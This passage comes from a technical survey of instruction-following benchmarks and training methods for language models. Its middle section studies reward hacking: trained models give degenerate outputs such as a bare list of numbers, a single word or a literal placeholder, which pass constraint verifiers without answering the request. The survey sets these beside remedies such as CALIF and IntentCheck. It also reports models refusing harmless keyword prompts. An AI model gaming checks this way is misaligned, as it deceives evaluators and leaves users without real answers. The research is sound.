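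$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}$$

This average was usually lower during the final answer when the model had reasoned first. Part of that drop is automatic because the weights at each step add up to 1, so several hundred extra tokens of reasoning leave less for every earlier token, whether or not the constraint still affects the answer. Better evidence is that the drop was larger when reasoning made the answer worse, at least in the small Qwen model the team examined most closely.

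Unlike Fu and colleagues, they found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and compliance. The tasks may explain the disagreement. IFEval's requests are mostly easy, so long reasoning there isn't a sign of a hard problem.

To recover the losses, the team trained a separate classifier for each model to predict when reasoning would help. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 59.0% to 69.7%, still below the 75.2% it scored without reasoning. Most other models also scored lower on IFEval with the classifier than without reasoning, so the classifier seems to have helped mainly by turning reasoning off.

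Having a model review its reasoning and answer, and revise the answer if necessary, worked better for the stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 92.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning. Very small models got worse, perhaps because they couldn't judge their own answers. On ComplexBench, reviewing lowered most models' scores. So on simple constraints, capable models seem to benefit from using the extra text to check a draft.

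### Reasoning in models from 2026

More recent work removes some of these confounds. Senthil Kumar compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that reasoning improved performance on constraints that need planning but reduced it on exact local rules. A single average can hide both effects. This difference also makes the 2025 results easier to reconcile, because many IFBench constraints need planning, while a ban on commas in a mathematics solution does not.

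The token budget can distort such comparisons too, as it may have done for the Gemini models in WISE. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test with several turns and constraints, changes only each model's reasoning setting and the sampling settings recommended for it. Every run gets 32,768 tokens, and if the reasoning is cut off at that limit, the response is scored as empty.

The best evidence that reasoning and compliance can improve together comes from *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Amazon researchers trained a 106-billion-parameter base model in eight stages. The model went through reinforcement learning on reasoning and coding before a stage on following instructions. During that stage, its score rose from 90.5% to 94.5% on IFEval and from 63.8% to 77.8% on IFBench.

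In a related experiment on GLM-4.5-Air, the instruction stage gained more when it followed reinforcement learning on reasoning than when it followed SFT alone. This suggests that reasoning training doesn't lastingly damage a model's ability to follow constraints. The reward in the instruction stage came partly from an LLM judge using a list of criteria, so the gain doesn't reflect automatic checks alone.

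*RAIN-Merging* (2026) describes another remedy, which requires no further gradient training. It combines the weights of a reasoning model with those of an instruction-trained model while preserving the format of the reasoning model's thinking.

Models also often fail to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as a limit on its length or a requirement to use a particular language. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six kinds of these instructions on open models including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every model followed them in less than 25% of its reasoning traces, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. A model that meets a word limit in its answer may therefore still exceed one on its reasoning.

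### IFBench scores in 2026

Chang and colleagues list strict prompt-level scores for their model and several open models of similar size.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air | 95.4% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5 (122B) | 93.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS (117B) | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 91.3% | 68.6% |
| Solar-Open (102B) | 88.0% | 57.7% |
| Mistral (119B) | 84.0% | 48.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | 83.0% | 33.6% |
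| INTELLECT-3 (106B) | 79.5% | 29.3% |

The team measured Rufus-Air, Nemotron, GLM and INTELLECT-3 with the same setup and took the other figures from public sources, so small differences between the two groups mean little. Scores have still risen a lot since 2025. Leading commercial models scored below 50% when IFBench came out, and several open models now score well above that. The scores of these models also span 48 points on IFBench and only 16 on IFEval, so IFBench separates them much better.

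The constraints may no longer be new to the models. IFBench's 58 types have been public since 2025, along with code for checking them, and developers can train on them just as they trained on IFEval's. Chang and colleagues screened their SFT data for leaked test prompts. They took about 20 eight-word phrases from each test item and removed any training example that contained at least half of one item's phrases, including 130 that matched IFBench. This method catches copied prompts but would probably miss an IFBench constraint attached to a different request, because the constraint is often only a small part of the prompt.

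## Responses that pass the check but do not answer the request (CALIF)

One IFBench prompt asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation that included exactly five numbers. The model wrote little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4", but it passed because the verifier only counts the numbers. Without the constraint, it gave a full explanation. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the full explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the constrained answer 2.00.

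The example comes from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which measured compliance and answer quality separately. A standard IFBench score covers only compliance, but Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, rates instruction following by that score alone. Leaving out answer quality matters even more in training, because RLVR makes a model more likely to write whatever earns the reward.

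### Early warnings and mixed rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues had already seen this problem in 2025. One of their prompts included a mathematics question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The response also had to contain at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, the word "interview" five times and four other keywords, including "shoulder". The trained model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never worked on the question.

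The training also hurt performance on ordinary requests. The Tülu model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. The team therefore tried adding a reward model's judgement to the verifier's reward. For an answer with verifier reward $V$ and reward-model score $S$, the total was

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

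The threshold of 7 was close to the reward model's average score. With a single constraint, a compliant answer earns 2 if the reward model rates it above the threshold and 0.5 if not. The reward model's adjustment matters less when a prompt has many constraints. A poor answer that meets five constraints earns 4.5, more than the 4 earned by a good answer that meets three.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
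|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Then trained on the verifier's reward alone | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Then trained on the mixed reward | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The mixed reward prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The team reports these scores after 1,100 steps, whereas its runs typically lasted about 2,000. Shorter training may therefore explain part of both the smaller loss and the smaller gain.

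*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, describes the same conflict. Training on the verifier alone made answers worse by human-preference measures. A badly written summary still earned the full reward if it stayed under 300 words. For models that always reason before answering, Nvidia's researchers gave 0 to any answer that broke a constraint and between 1 and 2 to any that complied, depending on how the reward model ranked it within its group. For a model that can also answer without reasoning, they did the constraint training only in the non-reasoning mode.

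Even with these precautions, the three models lost 2.1 to 3.6 points on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests that an LLM judge grades, while gaining 25 to 40 points on IFEval. The previous training stage, RLHF, had raised their ArenaHard scores by 18 to 20 points but lowered their IFEval scores by 12 to 21.

### Evidence from frontier models and Olmo 3

Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested in 2026, those with higher compliance on IFBench tended to give worse answers. The models they tested both with and without constraints all answered well without them. Adding the constraints lowered the quality of the answers, and it fell most for the models with the highest compliance.

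The team also compared three pairs of models from Olmo 3, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Each pair is one model after DPO and again after the reinforcement learning that followed. In all three pairs, the later version met the constraints more often but answered the request less well.

The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), is more optimistic. In one experiment, training on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on a mixture of tasks kept both high. The mixture included chat prompts for which an LLM judge supplied the reward, and according to the report, this judge kept the answers well formed. The results for the released models only partly support that conclusion.

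| Olmo 3 model | IFBench, DPO → final | AlpacaEval, DPO → final |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 28.3% → 41.6% | 50.6% → 52.1% |
| 7B Instruct | 29.3% → 32.3% | 43.3% → 40.9% |
| 32B Think, 750 steps | 34.4% → 47.6% | 78.6% → 74.2% |
| 32B Think, 2,300 steps | 34.4% → 68.1% | 78.6% → 69.1% |
| 32B Instruct | 36.3% → 39.7% | 69.7% → 59.8% |

The 7B models' changes on AlpacaEval are small, given that its scores vary by more than a point between runs. The 32B models lost much more, and the Think model kept losing as its training continued. However, only 22% to 29% of the training data was constraint prompts, and the rest was mathematics, code and chat. The 32B Instruct model had the largest fall on AlpacaEval but one of the smallest gains on IFBench, which suggests that constraint training wasn't the only cause.

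### What the verifier's reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ an answer. Up to a factor that is the same for every answer, the probability of the answer given both is

$$p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The best answer is therefore the one that maximises

$$\log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term is high if the answer meets the constraints. The second is high if the answer is a likely response to the request alone. With a perfect verifier, the first term is 1 for compliant answers and 0 for all others. The formula then amounts to sampling many answers to the request alone and discarding those that break a constraint. A bare string of five numbers would almost never be among the remaining answers, because it is an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation.

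The verifier's reward is a proxy for only the first term, so training on it can favour answers that meet the constraints but have little to do with the request. The results for the three Olmo pairs are consistent with this explanation, since their answers became less likely given the request alone as quality fell.

The missing term is easy to estimate. The frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is usually at hand during training anyway. It can score an answer of $|y|$ tokens by its average log-likelihood given only the request:

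$$\ell(y; x) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An average of −1.5 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 22%, and an average of −5.9 to about 0.3%.

### Why CALIF needs two bounds

Adding this likelihood to the reward taught Qwen3-1.7B to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, a language model assigns a high probability to another repetition, so each repetition raises the average likelihood. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Quality was even lower than with the verifier alone as the reward.

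CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) instead rewards likelihood within a range that it sets separately for each prompt. Before training, the starting model answers the prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The frozen copy then scores both answers given only the request. The score of the constrained answer is the lower bound $\ell_0$, and that of the unconstrained answer is the upper bound $\ell_1$. The lower bound represents how well the model handled the request under these constraints before training. An answer that scores above the upper bound is more predictable than the model's natural reply, which is a warning sign of repetition.

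With $r$ for the share of constraints met and $\ell$ for the new answer's likelihood score, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

An answer within the range that meets no constraint also gets 0. When the constrained answer scores higher than the unconstrained one, there is no range for the bonus, and CALIF keeps the verifier's reward up to $\ell_1$ and gives 0 above it.

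Suppose the bounds are −2.0 and −1.0, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, as in the main experiments. A bare list of five numbers with a score of −5.0 earns 1. An explanation that includes five numbers and scores −1.6 earns 1.1. A repetitive text that scores −0.4 earns 0 even if it meets the constraint.

Even a small bonus affects training because GRPO compares answers within a group. If four answers all comply and two fall within the range, the rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 1, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Once a model complies reliably on a prompt, the bonus alone determines the training signal. This may be why values of $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality in the team's tests.

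The next table shows how each part of the design affected Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning. Compliance is the share of IFBench prompts that pass the loose check, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Compliance | Quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier alone | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
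| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Removing the lower bound gave almost the same result as using the verifier alone, because very unlikely answers could then also receive the bonus. Removing the upper bound did less damage, but answers became longer and worse.

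Each bound comes from a single random answer, which could make the range unreliable. But when the team estimated the bounds from eight answers per prompt, compliance and quality hardly changed, whether the range was narrower or wider.

### Results over five model settings

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and the Tülu 3 8B model after DPO. They used the same training data as Pyatkin and colleagues.

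| Average of five settings | Compliance on IFBench | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Verifier alone | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

CALIF preserved quality but achieved only 43% of the compliance gain. GPT-5.6 Sol rated CALIF's answers better than those from verifier-only training in 78% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

The team then used three benchmarks whose criteria go beyond what a program can check. AdvancedIF uses rubrics written by experts, FollowBench adds constraints one at a time, and the third is ComplexBench. They provide nine measures for each of the five settings, or 45 in total. CALIF scored higher than the starting model on 40 of these, while verifier-only training did so on 14. On AdvancedIF, the Tülu model met every criterion in 27.7% of answers before training, 28.4% after verifier-only training and 32.9% after CALIF. Verifier-only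 training beat CALIF on four measures, all for output format on ComplexBench, the category closest to the training constraints. Some of the other differences are within the variation between runs, but the overall pattern is clear.

A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't work as well. With verifier-only training on Qwen3-1.7B, raising the penalty to 50 times its usual strength restored quality to 3.98, but compliance was only 23.0%, less than a percentage point higher than before training. The penalty discourages every change in the model's behaviour, including those that make it comply.

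The team also replaced the likelihood bonus with one for answers that an LLM judge rated above average. The judge was either the starting model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Source of the bonus | Tülu 3 8B: compliance | Tülu 3 8B: quality | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: compliance | Qwen3-4B with reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Starting model as judge | 28.1% | 4.64 | 39.3% | 5.23 |
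| Larger model as judge | 26.9% | 5.43 | 41.0% | 5.32 |

The larger judge gave better quality but lower compliance for both models. Part of its quality advantage comes from using the same grading instructions in training as in the final evaluation. Across 11 measures, including the three rubric benchmarks, CALIF scored best on 10 for Tülu and 7 for Qwen3-4B. It also needs only one extra pass of each answer through the frozen copy, rather than a second model.

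### Checking the intent, or repairing the damage later

The judge in that comparison could only add a small bonus, so a bare list of numbers would still earn 1 out of a possible 1.1 under CALIF. In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) reward an answer only if it passes both the constraint tests and a judge called IntentCheck, which identifies what the user wanted and checks whether the answer provides it.

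The team wrote trap prompts, which it calls trip wires, to measure hacking separately from the reward. One asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A model that returns `<<title>>` itself passes the format check without writing a title. Other traps detect empty list items, copied section markers and trivial repetition. The hack rate is the share of trap prompts on which the model shows at least one of these patterns. Training does not use the trap prompts, so the model gets no reward for learning to avoid them.

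IntentCheck lowered the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. During training with scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.7%. As in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model was not enough to prevent the problem. The true rates may be higher because the traps detect only known tricks.

Guo and colleagues criticise mixed rewards for trading compliance against general ability. Their own method may also involve some trade-off, since a model trained without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval and their best model with it scored 87.4%. But some of the extra passes probably came from responses that met the constraints without answering the request, and losing those is an improvement. No experiment has compared IntentCheck with CALIF directly.

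Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, dealt with the problem by training Nvidia's next model on the verifier alone first and using RLHF later to repair the damage to general answers. The finished model scored 82.9% on IFBench, almost the same as the 83.1% it had after constraint training, and 83.5% on ArenaHard. This shows that RLHF need not undo constraint training. But ArenaHard uses general requests, so its score doesn't measure the quality of the model's compliant answers on IFBench.

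### Reward hacking or the price of the constraint?

Some constraints would make almost any answer worse. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe that must not repeat any word, and a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. They checked IFBench by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but they concede that some constraints may seem contrived. The quality judges also grade answers against the request alone, and depth is one of their criteria, so a short answer can lose points even if the user asked for one.

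A fall in quality can thus have two parts. The first is the gap between the best possible answer and the best one that meets the constraint, which the constraint itself causes. The second is the gap between that compliant answer and what the model wrote, and only this gap is evidence of reward hacking.

The comparison of frontier models can't show whether the losses come from complying with constraints or from learned cheating. A model loses nothing on a constraint it ignores, so the most compliant models would show the largest losses even if none of them had learned to cheat. The string of five numbers is more convincing as an individual case of cheating, because an explanation can easily contain five numbers.

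The best evidence comes from prompts where the starting model already complied. After verifier-only training, the models still passed on many of these prompts, but the quality of their answers fell by an average of 1.26 points. With CALIF, quality rose by 0.01. The constraint can't explain the drop, because the same model had met it with a better answer before training. In one example, the user asked for a piece of code to be explained without using any word more than five times. The starting model complied with an explanation that scored 7. After verifier-only training, the model answered only "config", which also passed but scored 1.

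Few AlpacaEval requests state any constraint, so awkward constraints also can't explain why the Tülu model dropped from 33.5% to 21.3% on that benchmark. The trap prompts are further evidence, because nothing in a request for a title forces a model to return the placeholder.

On prompts that the models failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier alone and by only 0.28 with CALIF. This difference is harder to interpret because models trained with CALIF learned to meet fewer constraints, and these may have been the easier ones, where compliance reduces quality little. The difference may therefore overstate how much of the loss was avoidable.

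The uncertainty is greatest for IFBench's word-level rules, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. Verifier-only training raised compliance and lowered quality the most on these rules, and answers became much shorter. Researchers could measure how much such a rule itself lowers quality by asking skilled writers to follow it while answering the same requests, then having the judges grade their answers.

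## Many constraints in one prompt (IFScale)

IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints, while the instructions that companies write for deployed models can contain dozens or hundreds. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which tests models with up to 500 constraints. The model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list, and each word counts as one constraint.

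The team took the words from US companies' annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They removed near-duplicates and kept the 500 words that a small model found hardest to predict. They gave 20 models lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of ten, with five runs at each length. A script looked for the exact word, so "accountable" did not count as "accountability". If a model refused, returned a bare list or wrote something that an LLM judge found incoherent, the team tried again.

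| Keywords included | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
| Grok 3 | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 82.8% | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
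| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

These figures are the share of individual constraints each model met. The best model left out about 155 of the 500 required words, so no model came close to meeting all 500 constraints.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three patterns of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more, then fell and varied more from run to run. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined at a roughly steady rate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped early and then levelled off at 7% to 15%, which the team calls exponential decay.

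The weakest models seem to include about the same number of keywords however long the list is. Claude 3.5 Haiku included about 39 keywords from a list of 50, 43 from a list of 100, 42 from 250 and 43 from 500, so its accuracy fell because the list grew. It also took about 9 to 12 seconds at every list length, so its reports probably didn't get much longer. Many models in LIFEBench also had trouble writing more when asked to. GPT-4o fits the pattern less well, since its count rose from 41 keywords to 77.

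Some reasoning models may have reasoned less on the longest lists. At medium effort, o4-mini took 436 seconds for 250 keywords and included 86.8% of them. For 500 keywords, it took 29 seconds and included 34.4%. o3 at medium effort showed a similar drop in both time and accuracy, though response time is only a rough measure of how much a model reasons.

Most models' reports stayed coherent as the keyword lists grew, but an LLM judge scored those from o3 and o4-mini below the team's threshold for a plausible report. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so about every third word would have had to be a keyword to include them all.

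### The same test on models from 2026

Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a rerun of IFScale from about May 2026. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI systems. It first repeated the test on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and got results within 3 points of the originals for short lists and about 10 points for 500 words. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a 10,000-word vocabulary to find their limits.

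DeepSeek V4 Pro began to leave out required words when the prompt listed around 750, and it missed nearly half of them at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 required words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the required words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000.

The newer models also failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many prompts, apparently because the lists contained words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide", so Arize had to filter the vocabulary. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole token budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that a coherent report with 4,000 required terms wasn't practical.

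Arize concludes that models can now follow about ten times as many instructions as a year earlier, but acknowledges that the test measures only whether models include named words. A model can satisfy that kind of instruction at any point in its response, whereas it must follow a word limit or a ban on commas until the last token.

### The chance of meeting every constraint

A user with ten requirements usually wants all ten met. If a model meets constraint $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the constraints succeed or fail independently, then the probability of meeting all $n$ is

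$$P(\text{all met}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of ten constraints in about 60% of answers and all of twenty in about 36%. To meet all ten in 90% of answers, it would need to meet each one about 99% of the time.

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested this formula. Its benchmark, ManyIFEval, adds 1 to 10 constraints to each of 216 requests from IFEval. The request stays the same as constraints are added, so a harder task can't explain a lower score. The benchmark uses 15 of IFEval's 25 constraint types and combines only compatible ones. In the table, the third column of figures is the second raised to the tenth power.

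| ManyIFEval | One constraint, given alone | Each constraint, among ten | Predicted for all ten | All ten met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82% | 72% | 4% | 2% |

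The predictions are close but mostly a few points too high. One reason is that some constraints are harder than others, and multiplying unequal rates gives a lower result than raising their average to the power of the number of constraints. Harada and colleagues instead multiplied the constraints' individual rates. Their formula missed the true joint rate by an average of 2 points when those rates were measured among ten constraints, and by 34 points when they were measured one constraint at a time.

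As constraints accumulate, a model has more chances to fail and also becomes less likely to meet each one. If GPT-4o had kept its 94% rate on every constraint, it would have met all ten about 54% of the time. But its rate per constraint fell to 85%, which lowers the prediction to 20%. The formula therefore describes how failures combine well, but rates from testing constraints one at a time greatly overestimate how often a model will meet them all.

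An average can also hide a single constraint that nearly always fails. In the team's second benchmark, models write short Python programs under up to six style rules. With all six, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met 80% of the individual rules. If it met each rule independently at that rate, about 26% of programs would satisfy all six, but only 1% did. The model kept lines within 79 characters in 97% of programs when that was the only rule, but in 2% when the other five were added. The team doesn't identify the cause, but one of the other rules requires a licence notice, which the model may have copied with long lines.

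More reasoning helped on ManyIFEval. o3-mini met all ten constraints in 53% of answers at low reasoning effort, 64% at medium and 78% at high. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 listed the constraints in its reasoning and planned how to meet each one.

### Mixed constraints and recent models

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. These range from ordinary constraints, such as a fixed number of sentences, to ones closer to puzzles, such as a sentence that correctly states its own word count.

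GPT-5.5, which could include 99% of 5,000 keywords in Arize's test, met all the constraints in fewer than half of the prompts once each prompt had seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. The kind of constraint seems to explain most of the contrast with Arize's results. Across the models, compliance with required words fell from 98% when that was the only constraint to 80% over all prompts, while compliance with an exact number of sentences fell from 100% to 54%. Compliance generally fell most for constraints that a model has to track throughout the answer.

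The test settings also caused some of the failures. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output cap from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on prompts that were possible to satisfy were refusals, so their scores partly reflect how readily they refuse.

At eight constraints, the models met 41% of individual constraints on average and all eight in 5.7% of prompts. The product formula gives only 0.08% for all eight (0.41 to the eighth power). The observed rate is higher because both figures are averages over very different models. If one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another never meets any, their average for individual constraints is 40%. The first model meets all eight 17% of the time and the second never does, so their average for meeting all eight is about 8%.

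Vasileva also measured whether constraints tend to fail together by correlating the pass-or-fail results for pairs of constraints. The average correlation over 601 pairs was 0.067, where 0 means no relationship. The few high correlations came from constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, writing the wrong number of sentences also breaks an acrostic that needs one sentence for each letter.

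She then tried three ways to raise joint success, each on three models. Asking for a plan before the answer made no consistent difference. Models handled about one or two more constraints when they were asked to check and revise their answer, or when she sampled five answers and counted the prompt as passed if any complied. The gain from five samples was only about two fifths of what independent attempts would have produced, because a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again.

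### Numerous constraints and conflicting ones

A model can fail a long list of constraints because it has many chances to make a mistake, or because two of the constraints conflict, in which case no model could meet them all. The risk of a conflict grows quickly with the number of constraints, since four constraints form 6 pairs and twelve form 66. Vasileva's compatibility check rejected about 32% of random combinations of four constraints and about 98% of combinations of twelve. Everyday requirements probably conflict less often than the ones in her collection, but someone who keeps adding rules to a prompt may still contradict an earlier one without noticing.

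She also wrote 444 impossible prompts to see which constraint the models would give up. One asked for a text without the letter "e" that included the word "telephone". In such conflicts, models included the required word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a requirement for numbers, they kept the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. These choices were consistent across models, so they probably don't reflect what a particular user would consider more important.

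Many constraints are compatible but still make each other harder to follow. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects with the MOSAIC benchmark. Its 4,000 prompts are requests for marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and staff memos, each with 1 to 20 constraints from a list of 21. The constraints resemble real writing rules that organizations set, such as limiting sentences to 25 words, keeping a consistent tone and giving a reason for every claim.

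For each pair of constraints, the team measures how often an answer meets both. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time, it should meet both about 81% of the time if the two are independent. A clearly higher rate would suggest that meeting one constraint makes the other easier to meet, and a clearly lower rate would suggest that they conflict. Purpura and colleagues found pairs of both kinds among the five models they tested. This is consistent with Vasileva's weak correlations, because a few pairs can interact strongly even if most hardly interact.

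In MOSAIC, a longer list also contains more of the difficult pairs. A given pair of constraints appears in about 5% of random lists of five but in 90% of lists of twenty, because a list of twenty leaves out only one of the 21 constraints. A decline between those lengths therefore reflects both the number of constraints and the conflicts between them. ManyIFEval separates these effects better, since its constraints are compatible and its requests don't change.

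Rules that seem to conflict can sometimes all be followed if they apply to different parts of the text. For example, a report can have no bullet points in its introduction and three in its conclusion. But the model then has to track where each rule applies, which is also difficult. LongGenBench sets requirements for particular weeks of a diary or floors of a building, and GPT-4o mini met only a third of them.

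### Where a constraint stands in the list

To measure the effect of position, IFScale divides the error rate for the last third of the keywords by the rate for the first third. A ratio above 1 means the model missed late keywords more often than early ones. The ratio was generally highest at around 150 to 200 keywords, and with more keywords it moved towards 1.0 to 1.5 for most models. At 250 keywords, it was 2.89 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.67 for GPT-4.1.

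Jaroslawicz and colleagues interpret the later decline as a change from selective to uniform failure once a model is overwhelmed. For the weakest models, however, the ratio has to fall because they miss almost every keyword. Llama 4 Scout missed 93.3% of 500 keywords, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.25 even if it had missed every word in the last two thirds of the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed far fewer, had a slightly higher ratio at 500 keywords (1.78) than at 250 (1.67). The ratio is unreliable for short lists because models make so few errors on them.

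Vasileva found almost no link between position and compliance in prompts with up to 12 constraints in random order. Purpura and colleagues report higher compliance at some positions, including the start and end of the list. Their measure pools lists of different lengths, so many first constraints come from short lists, while every fifteenth constraint comes from a list of at least 15. List length could therefore explain part of any decline with position. Putting the most important requirements first is probably worthwhile in a very long prompt, but there is little evidence that it helps in a short one.

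### When every sampled answer fails

The product formula also causes a problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, the model meets each one half the time, and the reward is 1 only for an answer that meets all six. One answer in 64 earns the reward. If training samples $G$ answers to a prompt with $n$ constraints, each met with probability $p$, the probability that none succeeds is

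$$(1 - p^n)^G$$

With eight answers, all of them fail about 88% of the time, so GRPO usually learns nothing from the prompt. Sampling 16 answers lowers the figure only to 78%. A better starting model helps much more. If it meets each constraint 80% of the time, all eight answers fail only 9% of the time. The true share of wasted prompts is probably higher than calculated, because Vasileva's repeated samples tended to fail on the same prompts.

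The usual remedy is partial credit, as in Pyatkin and colleagues' reward for the number of constraints met. This restores a training signal whenever the answers meet different numbers of constraints, but it can favour the easy ones. Suppose a prompt sets five formatting rules and a word limit. Two answers meet all the formatting rules but exceed the word limit, while two others keep to the limit but break two formatting rules. The first two earn 5/6 and the others 4/6, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1 respectively. Training then makes the overlong answers more likely, although the model most needs to learn the word limit.

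### Relabelling failed answers

Zhang and colleagues keep the all-or-nothing reward but reuse failed answers by pairing them with a version of the prompt that leaves out the constraints they broke. Training makes a reused answer more likely under the shortened prompt and less likely under the original. Cai and colleagues made a similar comparison for word limits, keeping the answer fixed and changing the prompt.

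For every prompt, the model writes six answers, and the method selects two failures to reuse. It ranks the failures by

$$F(y) = F_{\text{div}}(y) + \lambda F_{\text{int}}(y), \qquad \lambda = 2 \times 1.05^s$$

where $F_{\text{int}}$ is the share of constraints met and $s$ is the training step. $F_{\text{div}}$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain it was, summed over all the tokens in the answer. The growing weight is meant to favour varied answers early in training and nearly compliant ones later.

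The published formula sums entropy over tokens, which could prevent this schedule from working as intended. An answer of 400 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 would score 200 for diversity, while the constraint term starts at no more than 2 and would take about 95 steps to reach a similar size. Until then, the selection would tend to favour long answers. Averaging the entropy over tokens would avoid this, and the team's code may do so.

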